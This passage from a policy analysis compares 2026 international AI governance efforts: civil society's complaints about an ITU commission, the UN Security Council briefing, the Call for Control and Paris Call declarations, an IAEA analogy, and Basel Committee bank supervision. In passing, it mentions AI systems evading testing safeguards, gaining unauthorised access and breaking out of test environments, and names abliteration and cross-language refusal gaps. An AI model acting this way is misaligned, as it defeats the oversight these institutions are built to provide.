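On 9 July, more than 45 organisations and experts objected to an "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" in both the Commission's membership and its governance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published their *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

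The signatories pointed out that ITU has for more than two decades helped carry forward the World Summit on the Information Society, which established that governments and companies alone should not settle internet policy. They praised the Dialogue's co-chairs for trying to include civil society and academics, which makes their complaint about the Commission harder to dismiss as routine. They asked ITU to give both groups places on the Commission and a regular channel for advising it, and to explain how the Commission's work relates to that of the Panel and the Dialogue.

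Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people AI has harmed. This is a practical argument as well as one about fairness, because if an AI service fails people in a refugee camp, the failure may not appear in the company's own records.

The letter called companies "indispensable participants" and did not ask ITU to remove any of them. It sought to widen the Commission, whose members can object before a call to action goes out, which outside consultation doesn't allow. The Commission says its members already include civil society, and its home page promises new commissioners with a wider range of perspectives. Whether that answers the letter depends on who they are. A foundation that depends on technology companies for money, for instance, would add a different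 kind of organization to the Commission but little independence.

### Executives at the Security Council

The four outside speakers at the Council's September briefing were Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI executive told reporters the day before that Altman planned to ask for common benchmarks for measuring AI capabilities and companies' safeguards. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

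Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Developers would then need permission, whereas common tests and incident reports would not by themselves let a government stop a release. Amodei has separately supported giving an American agency that power.

In IPS Journal, the former OECD official Gabriela Ramos criticised the choice of speakers because nobody from civil society was included. She also objected that, apart from member states' representatives, no woman and nobody from the Global South spoke. She wrote that the Council could have invited Ressa, who chairs the Panel with Bengio and would have met the last two objections.

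Ramos also thought the discussion was too narrow because it left out AI's effects on jobs, inequality and young people's mental health, and focused too much on technical fixes and too little on the economic structures behind the problems. She wanted the Council to consider a call by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat said the narrower subject was meant to draw attention to the practical risk of AI escaping control in ways that threaten international security, including the possibility that interacting algorithms could start a war. Ramos herself reports that many Council members were wary of intruding on the work of other UN agencies. These reasons explain why the Council didn't discuss jobs or mental health, but not why it heard three company executives and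 only one independent scientist.

The Council had heard from no companies at its AI debate a year earlier, in September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the expected speakers as Secretary-General António Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. It is reasonable to hear from developers about a risk in their own systems, but Krishna and Morgan's result, that a second adviser with the same bias adds nothing, suggests that the Council would have learned more if it had replaced one of the executives with someone whose interests differed. Delangue's interests may partly have differed, since his company depends on openly shared models and could lose from rules that suit OpenAI and Anthropic.

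### "Tech at the Table"

The week before that briefing, New York University's Center on International Cooperation, where Camelli and de Mooij work, published a paper on how bodies like these should deal with companies. *Tech at the Table* (2026) argues that companies already take part in international AI governance, but that nobody has defined who participates, why, how their contributions are used or what they must answer for afterwards.

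The researchers surveyed 32 "private-sector actors", and a plurality thought stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. This conflicts with the common assumption that businesses uniformly oppose binding rules, although the researchers acknowledge that their sample can't show what the private sector as a whole thinks.

The sample is weak evidence even about its largest group. A plurality is only the most common answer, so if a question had five possible answers, eight of the 32 respondents (25%) could form one. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for an estimate near 50%. People who agree to answer a university's questions about international governance also probably favor it more than people who decline.

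A larger majority wouldn't show that the rules were good for the public either. A business that buys AI models may want binding rules for the companies that make them, while a large developer may want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the finding does suggest that a UN official who never proposes mandatory rules, assuming that every company will resist them, may be giving up too early.

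The paper proposes three design principles: role-based participation, independently assessable reporting and structural accountability. The researchers want to replace occasional consultation with access, information and responsibilities settled in advance. The Commission is a useful body for testing these principles because its members include executives.

Role-based participation would match each company's part to what it can contribute. Vodafone and the African operator MTN could advise on internet access, and Nvidia could explain what limits the supply of chips. When the Commission judged whether too few companies control computing, Nvidia would leave the room, or at least not help write the conclusions. Benioff could still chair a discussion of AI skills, but somebody from outside the industry would chair the one on how much governments should intervene.

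Reporting would be independently assessable only if an outsider could check what a company had done. A cloud provider that promised computing time to African researchers, for example, would have to state how many hours it would provide, by what date and at what price, and let someone else confirm the figures with the recipients. The Broadband Commission's targets partly met this standard, since anyone can see from ITU's statistics that billions of people remain offline. But all the members shared the targets, so no particular member had to explain the failure to meet them.

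Structural accountability would mean deciding beforehand what happens after a failure of that kind. ITU could publish a list of unkept promises or remove the member concerned. Removal would be a weak sanction, since the commission has no legal powers and a company would lose mainly prestige. ITU could also require commissioners to declare their interests, as the Panel's members must. In the Center on International Cooperation's paper *Governing the Machine*, Nur Laiq, one of its four authors, called for strict transparency and conflict-of-interest rules to keep cooperation with technology companies from becoming "institutional capture".

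### Universality against speed

At the July summit, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI rules. She replied that agreement among 193 member states is "not only not easy, but this is also almost impossible". She added that countries could never build the UN today.

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose every country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text. All seven members of the G7 would accept it 93% of the time, but all 193 members of the UN would do so only 14% of the time. Countries negotiate in blocs, so their decisions aren't independent and the true odds are better, but drafters still have a strong incentive to remove anything a single government might reject.

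The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority. The more serious obstacle is that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, opposes international control. The day before the Security Council briefing, Trump told the Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that governments should build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practice. The Assembly could pass a resolution over US objections, but it couldn't make the United States regulate American companies.

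A smaller club would face the same objection if the United States belonged to it. The lunch in Évian involved seven governments and produced no formal commitment. The case for small clubs is therefore strongest for detailed technical work, where Camelli and de Mooij concede that the G7 and the OECD can move faster than the UN.

Camelli and de Mooij mainly reply that small clubs leave out most of the people AI affects. They cite one count of 118 countries that have no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, and another of more than 150 that have no large AI computing hub. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's population. Camelli and de Mooij argue that if only these governments and their companies write the rules, the rules will reflect the balance of power among them. Norway, which later joined Finland in leading the call for an international agency, funded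 their paper, but the funding doesn't affect the counts.

Inclusion gives these countries a hearing but not control. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and their host governments have the power to slow the AI race, and that the UN can only ensure the rest of the world has some say in its direction. Governments outside the United States can still use what they learn at the UN when deciding which models to buy or allow into their markets.

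Some useful work doesn't require a new regulator or the agreement of all 193 UN member states. Laiq suggests that the UN look for shared interests among smaller groups of states. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute says it should focus on problems that cross borders, such as detecting and sharing information about AI incidents. Amodei also asked the Security Council for incident reporting, and China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms. The United States and China were discussing their own channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, so even governments that disagree about a global regulator may accept incident reporting.

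Technical standards are another route, and companies help draft them. Besides its member states, ITU has more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models, which its backers call the first of its kind. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading the effort to turn this work into a testing system. Such standards are voluntary until a government or customer requires them, but whoever writes the benchmark strongly influences which models count as safe. At the summit Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, lamented that Western executives no longer know what ITU is.

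The General Assembly can reconsider the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Oweke hopes they might then get enough authority to start work on common norms. He said that supporters of any UN role beyond hosting frank discussions would have to win over the US government, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

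## Two declarations of autumn 2026: one signed by governments alone, one signed with firms

Governments that want stronger international control of AI can at least say so without American consent. In autumn 2026 they issued two declarations on frontier AI. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters on 21 September, and only political leaders signed it. On 9 November governments, companies and a few research groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a largely virtual meeting hosted by President Macron. Neither declaration is a treaty or contains a penalty. They address many of the same issues, so comparing them gives some idea of what changes when companies sign too.

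### Who signed and who stayed away

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had 22 signatories as of 21 September. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. That may be why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, or another country may have joined.

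The official lists for the Paris Call differ. The latest, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dates from 10 November and names nine countries: France and the eight whose leaders attended. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* distinguishes those eight from the six countries that signed, and the Canadian prime minister's office also lists six, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch list probably includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom because they took part. It omits Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list.

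| | Call for Control (official list of 21 September) | Paris Call (Canadian list of signatures on 9 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway (the Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) |
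| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Other groups | None | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| Absent | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta |

The United States sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the Paris meeting but did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. The European Commission, which can fine AI developers under the AI Act, signed the September text, but Al Bayan notes that the list of participants in Paris included no official EU representative.

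Ten companies signed in Paris, but most are not frontier developers. Synthesia makes AI video software, for example, and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators. The Paris Call's promises for "developers of frontier models" therefore matter mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps for Microsoft and Mistral.

### The clauses compared

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
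| Testing before release | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" in companies' safety protocols | No separate test before release; a common evaluation framework, and compliance with national safety standards throughout a model's life |
| Independent evaluators | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reporting | Governments share reports of serious safety incidents | Governments and companies share information on serious incidents and early warning signs |
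| Shutdown | Nothing | Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including in training and internal use |
| Liability | Nothing | Policymakers recognise the need for clearer law on large-scale damage |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The September leaders' demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it looks, because they asked companies to include mandatory tests in their safety protocols but did not ask governments to require the tests by law. A company could make testing mandatory for its own staff and later change the policy. The leaders also did not say what should happen if a model fails.

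Their demand on outside evaluators was clearer, since an evaluator without enough access can't do the job. In Paris, the developers promised only to "support" such evaluations, and only if the support is appropriate (a condition they included twice), proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". They named nobody to judge what is appropriate, so presumably each developer decides for itself. The last condition helps a reluctant company most, because it can keep whatever terms it already gives evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already had agreements for CAISI to test their models before release, so this promise may have changed little for them.

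Readers of the news coverage could easily miss these conditions. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a statement from the French presidency, reports that developers promised to facilitate evaluation by qualified independent experts but mentions no conditions. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, was closer to the text in reporting a commitment to permit "some" independent testing.

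In another, stricter passage of the Paris Call, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This gives officials something to enforce if their country has such standards. The EU has the AI Act and its code of practice, but the US federal government still relies mostly on voluntary testing, and most leading developers are American.

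The Paris Call is more detailed on incident reporting than the September text. It covers cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and "precursor signals", which could include a near miss in a laboratory. It also covers reports between companies, so that one developer could warn another about a dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening such reporting. They set no deadline for reports, though a warning that arrives a month late may be useless.

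The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository for material such as test methods and stress-test results. The September leaders had asked only for more transparency in general. A standard format would let outsiders compare two companies' models, which is hard when each company chooses its own tests. But the signatories did not settle who decides whether a result is sensitive, and a developer has reason to call its worst results sensitive.

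Policymakers in Paris also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who want to report systemic risks without retaliation. This could help regulators, who otherwise know mainly what developers choose to disclose. An engineer who saw a dangerous test result could report it even if the company had left it out of the public repository.

Putting the clause on liability into effect would require new laws. Policymakers recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Either a law that made developers pay for all such damage or one that capped their payments at a low figure would provide that certainty. The developers did not accept any liability themselves.

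### The shutdown commitment

The developers' firmest promise in Paris, made without the qualifier "where appropriate", was to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model operations "within their control", even for models still in training or used only inside the company. The September leaders had not asked for anything similar, although they cited AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

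Tests before release can come too late to prevent such incidents, because a model can do damage during training or while the company's own staff are using it. On this point, the companies went further than the governments had asked.

The phrase "within their control" limits the promise. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can run a copy that the company can't switch off. Developers acknowledged a related risk, that users can strip a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (altering the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests). They also acknowledged the importance of preserving open-weight development. Several signatories, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, publish or distribute open-weight models, so they had an interest in that wording.

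The companies also promised to have a shutdown mechanism but did not commit to when they would use it. A developer could keep this promise and still continue training a model after seeing it break out of its test environment. A fuller commitment would list the events that require a shutdown and let someone outside the company order one. Still, it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a mechanism exists and works than to judge whether a company's support for evaluators was "appropriate".

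### How much the companies' signatures explain

The companies had an obvious reason to limit what they promised, and the position of the conditions fits this explanation. All four conditions are in the sentence that commits developers to support evaluations, while the general sentence on strict compliance has none. If the French hosts had preferred vaguer language, they would probably have softened both sentences.

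Governments were also cautious about their own obligations. In September, the leaders made their toughest demands of companies, which had not signed, and asked UN member states only to "explore" an institution. In Paris, policymakers merely recognised the need for liability laws they would have to pass themselves. So the word "mandatory" appears in a demand on companies that had not agreed to it, while the promise by companies that signed in Paris is qualified by "where appropriate". Some of this difference comes from one being a demand and the other a promise, and would probably have appeared whoever had signed.

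Five of the six governments that signed in Paris had also signed in September, so the change of governments explains less than one might expect. The sixth was France, whose absence from the first declaration made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. As host, France probably had more influence over the Paris text than any other government, and Mistral, one of the companies that signed, is French. The Élysée put the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) online at 8:35 on the evening of the meeting, so the drafters must have settled most of the wording beforehand. The list of people on the video call therefore does not reliably show who wrote it.

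The companies' interests also do not easily explain why the Paris Call creates no new institution, since Altman and Amodei had both called for international testing standards earlier in the year. France may have left an institution out in the hope that the Trump administration, which openly opposed international control, would sign. Germany, the Commission and other supporters of the September text were also absent, which left fewer governments to argue for an institution.

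The two declarations also had different purposes. Norway and Finland wanted to start a process among UN members, whereas Macron was following up the G7 lunch in Évian and wanted commitments from the people who attended. In the weeks between the declarations, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the White House accord to engage outside auditors. The phrase "existing practices and arrangements" could partly refer to that promise. If so, the companies could use the same auditors for the accord and Macron's declaration.

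The shutdown promise clearly depended on the companies, because governments could only have demanded it. The companies probably also caused much of the weaker wording on evaluators, but had little to do with the missing institution. A draft from before the companies commented would be a much better test of their influence than a comparison of the two finished texts.

The companies also helped set the agenda for the declaration they did not sign, although they had no seat in the decision. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives".

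### The nuclear model

Støre compared the institution he and Stubb had proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The leaders' text describes a body able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The IAEA does the first two for nuclear technology.

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. They aim to detect within a month the diversion of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

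Inspectors checking declared sites in Iraq missed a secret nuclear weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice and take environmental samples. It applies only in countries that accept it, about 140 so far. The agency can't punish violations, so its board reports them to the Security Council, whose response depends on its permanent members. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

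An AI agency would first need something to measure. The obvious candidate is computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. With 10,000 chips, a developer would reach the threshold in

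10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take three days. An agency that aimed to detect a violation within a month, as the IAEA does with plutonium, could find the model already finished. It would need continuous monitoring of large data centres, or advance notice of each training run.

The September leaders wrote of capability thresholds, which are closer to the danger but harder to verify. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they can only learn what a model can do by testing it, and tests may miss something. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a limit on calculations gradually becomes too loose. And a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so checking that nothing is missing would not reveal the theft.

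The agency would also need access to data centres and unreleased models, with rules to protect trade secrets. It could get that access through national governments, as the IAEA does when a country requires a private power company to admit inspectors. The developers' agreement would be useful but not essential, as long as their governments had joined.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for deciding which countries to inspect. It exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from mandatory inspections, although all five have volunteered some civilian sites. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Under an AI treaty with the same exemption, inspectors would go mainly to countries without a frontier developer, while a treaty that dropped it would need the consent of the United States and China, which did not sign even the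 September declaration.

States could still start with a smaller agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and began with limited inspections and help for civilian nuclear programmes. An AI agency could begin by publishing test methods, training evaluators and collecting incident reports. The September leaders wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That access would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. Støre's comparison goes further than the text he signed, since the leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution and did not mention compulsory inspections.

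### Critics of both texts

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement, Stanciuc reports. She adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Such a limit might require every company to stop deploying a model if it gave a certain level of help with biological weapons. Without shared limits, two developers could get the same alarming test result and both claim to have kept their promises, even if one released its model and the other held back.

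The French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On the day of the signing, Macron emphasised that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility. That does not answer the complaint about enforcement. Supporters could better reply by pointing to the clause on national standards, since countries with an AI law can punish companies under that law. CeSIA's criticism still holds for countries without one.

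The same criticism applies to the September declaration, which did not create an agency, specify the capability thresholds or set up a mandatory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the declaration's effort to prevent harm but argued that society was losing control of the companies, not the technology (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce European law and laws against hacking now, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

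Spielkamp is right that this would be faster, since the AI Office could already fine the largest companies billions, although the AI Act does not provide for prison. But his plan depends on the EU and the US acting, and Kenya or Moldova could do little to make either of them do so. An international institution might be the only way for those governments to influence a developer, and working towards one doesn't stop the EU from enforcing its own law.

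### What governments did next

WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the September declaration the day it appeared and urged UN member states to explore the proposed institution. That day, the UN's Scientific Panel also released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, and Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel on this. Only governments can create the institution, and their next scheduled chance to discuss it together is the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

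The Paris signatories named the September declaration among the efforts they were building on. They also recognised an existing network of government AI institutes as a way to make evaluations more comparable, so this requires no new organisation. Both declarations remain open to new signatures.

Andy Burnham and Sanae Takaichi, the prime ministers of Britain and Japan, attended in Paris but probably did not sign. Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and intends to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reports. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two most important governments missing from the declarations, so Britain could discuss common standards with them there. Takaichi wanted closer technical cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries may supervise models differently. Her position would allow governments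 to share test methods and results while each decides for itself whether to stop a release.

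## Officials deciding among themselves: bank supervisors and the first AI equivalents

Bank supervisors began working together in the 1970s in roughly the way Takaichi has in mind, with governments sharing methods while each makes its own decisions. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and disrupted currency markets. The committee's first paper, in 1975, set out how home and host countries should share the supervision of banks' foreign branches, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. Members did not agree on a common capital rule until 1988.

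Wheeler's Brookings commentary on the companies' proposal for a standards body credits G7 leaders with creating the Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. He may have been thinking of Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the crisis. The date matters to anyone who wants to copy the Committee for AI. A Committee founded after the 2008 crisis that produced its main rules two years later would be a much more encouraging precedent than the real one, which needed 13 years to agree on its first capital ratio.

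### How the Committee works

The Basel Committee's members are 45 central banks and supervisory agencies from 28 jurisdictions. Germany, for example, sends a member of the central bank's executive board and the head of banking supervision at its financial regulator, as the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* explains. Banks have no seat, but they respond to consultations. The officials then negotiate the final text, which needs unanimous agreement.

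Outsiders see little of that negotiation. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Committee as "long considered a private club" for central bankers. According to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), the Committee met four times a year while it was writing Basel II, the 2004 accord, and published no record of who attended, what they discussed or which outsiders they had consulted. It still doesn't release minutes, even after adopting a rule.

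The Committee's standards have no legal force. Members promise in its charter to apply them fully to their internationally active banks, and each then has to write them into its own law. The EU passes legislation, while in the United States the Federal Reserve and other agencies issue regulations under powers they already have. Any country may set stricter rules. Since 2012 the members have reviewed one another's rules and published the results, and many changed their national rules during the reviews. Virtually every country with active international banks adopted the 1988 accord, including countries outside the Committee.

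National legislators could in theory reject a standard, but Lall argues that in practice they rarely can, because capital rules are so technical. Supervisors therefore have considerable freedom from elected politicians. Their defenders see this as a strength, and it also makes it important to know who else supervisors listen to.

### What a bank gains from using its own model

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Under the 1988 accord, a bank needed capital of at least 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk:

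capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan.

Government bonds could have a weight of 0%, while loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a corporate loan of $100 million needed $8 million of capital. The weights were crude enough that a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as an overdraft of the same size. Banks could therefore earn more by moving to riskier borrowers within the same category.

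Basel II partly fixed this by letting large banks estimate the risk with their own models, if their supervisors approved. A bank whose model gave the corporate loan a weight of 40% needed only $3.2 million in capital. In 2017 the Committee limited such savings with an "output floor", which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weight is still 100% and the loan is the bank's only asset, the floor raises the requirement to $5.8 million.

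| Rule | Capital for a $100 million loan | Lending that $8 million of capital supports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight of 100% | $8 million | $100 million |
| Modelled weight of 40% | $3.2 million | $250 million |
| Modelled weight of 40%, with the floor | $5.8 million | $138 million |

Suppose the bank loses 5% of the loan. With $8 million of capital, it has $3 million left. With $3.2 million, it is insolvent, and its depositors and other lenders are short by $1.8 million. Yet shareholders generally prefer the bank to hold the smaller amount, because equity costs it more than debt. If the difference is six percentage points a year, holding $4.8 million less equity saves $288,000 a year on this one loan, and the bank that saves this money employs the people who build the model.

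The floor works like the ceiling in the consultation model, but it applies to a bank's total. A bank can therefore still hold $3.2 million against one loan if its models reduce the capital required by less on other loans. The Committee wanted to reduce the large, unexplained differences between banks' own calculations, which had made their reported ratios much less credible during the financial crisis.

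### Lall and Young on Basel II

Lall argues that large international banks captured Basel II because they reached the officials first. He reconstructed the order of events from the Basel Committee's documents, press releases, interviews and other sources, a method called process tracing. His main example is the use of internal models.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks, began pressing for internal models in November 1997. Officials were sceptical at first. In 1998 economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles" to using the banks' ratings, and two economists at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every Committee member supported the idea, and officials were working informally with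 the IIF on the details.

Small banks mostly learned of this from the second draft in 2001. An executive at an American association of community banks told Lall that by then the approach was "already set in stone". Five large developing countries objected at a private meeting in 2002, and the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to derail the process. McDonough was a close friend of the IIF's managing director, and a former chairman of the Committee had helped found the IIF. Lall thinks these personal ties, more than money, explain how the large banks knew what was coming.

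The strongest part of his case is that the result contradicted the Committee's promise to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system. But an official American study projected that minimum capital requirements would fall by an average of 15.5% at banks using the advanced models. A later study by the Committee found reductions of up to 26.7% for such banks and an increase of 1.7% for banks on the standard approach.

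Officials had also seen models fail. Bankers Trust, an American bank, used a model to estimate a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. It reported exceeding that loss on five days in one quarter, when fewer than one would be expected in about 63 trading days. The Committee had accepted this type of model for trading risks in 1996 and kept it in Basel II.

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied the same accord and came to a more cautious conclusion. Using extensive archives and interviews with participants, he found that the lobbyists had unprecedented access but that it did not always give them influence. When they did have influence, they sometimes made the rules stricter.

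Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), uses process tracing and statistical comparison to examine lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, but no single condition was enough for success.

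Much of the disagreement between Lall and Young comes from how they choose their cases. Lall picks the parts of the accord that turned out lax and looks for the lobbying behind them, so he is likely to find successful lobbying. Young starts from the campaigns, which lets him count failures too. But a lobby can lose most of its campaigns and still get what it wants by winning the most valuable one. Internal models set the capital requirements of the world's largest banks, and Young's finding about campaigns in general doesn't show that the banks lost on internal models, or that they deserved to win.

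The supervisors may have found the banks' argument convincing, since the 1988 weights were crude. But that is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because economists at two of the supervisors' own central banks had just reported that the banks' systems weren't ready.

Lall also argued that early decisions become nearly impossible to reverse, but later events count against this claim. In June 2016 the IIF sent the Committee an 83-page letter opposing curbs on internal models, which it said would hurt lending (Treasury & Risk, 2016). The Committee adopted the output floor the next year anyway. It also completed a leverage ratio, which requires a minimum of capital against all assets regardless of risk. Lall had listed this ratio among the measures the banks had weakened. But the floor came 13 years after Basel II, and only after a global financial crisis.

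### Supervisors and their national champions

Lall thinks large banks benefited regardless of nationality. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, instead found that supervisors tended to side with the largest banks from their own country. The researchers tracked where regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan stood on 30 issues in Basel II and III, using positions leaked to the trade publication Risk.net, supplemented with speeches and official documents.

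A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it, and the effect was stronger when the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign rivals. The views of smaller banks made no difference. Because the Committee needs unanimity, a few determined objectors can weaken a rule, but Haselmann and colleagues judged that only 11 of the 30 proposals were diluted in some way.

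The output floor is an example. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, who was responsible for bank supervision at the German central bank, called it "a reasonable approach". In November 2016 he listed "not introducing an output floor" as one of Germany's two priorities for the negotiations. The researchers attribute the change to the floor's likely effect on Germany's largest bank, which might have fallen short of capital if the floor had been introduced.

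A supervisor could have a good reason for this, since the failure of a country's largest bank would harm everyone in it. Haselmann and colleagues tested that explanation. If supervisors cared mainly about stability at home, they should have paid more attention to small banks in countries where those banks together had a larger share of the market, but they did not. Support for the largest banks was also strongest among regulators who had previously worked for large banks. The researchers concede that they can't fully separate the possible motives. Also, people who leak a committee's business may prefer to leak its disagreements, which would make national conflict look more common than it was.

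Even in 1988, according to Lall, American regulators wanted an international capital rule partly to defend their banks against Japanese competition. The rule arguably served both the public and American banks. But when officials regard firms' interests as their country's own, those interests are still represented on a committee that excludes the firms.

### The network of AI institutes

The closest AI equivalent to the early Basel Committee is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. China is not a member. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), the members describe themselves as technical organisations.

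After a later meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members dropped "safety" from the name, although the science of testing remains useful for AI safety.

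Much of their work is about getting comparable results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, joined by Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, which an institute testing only in English would miss.

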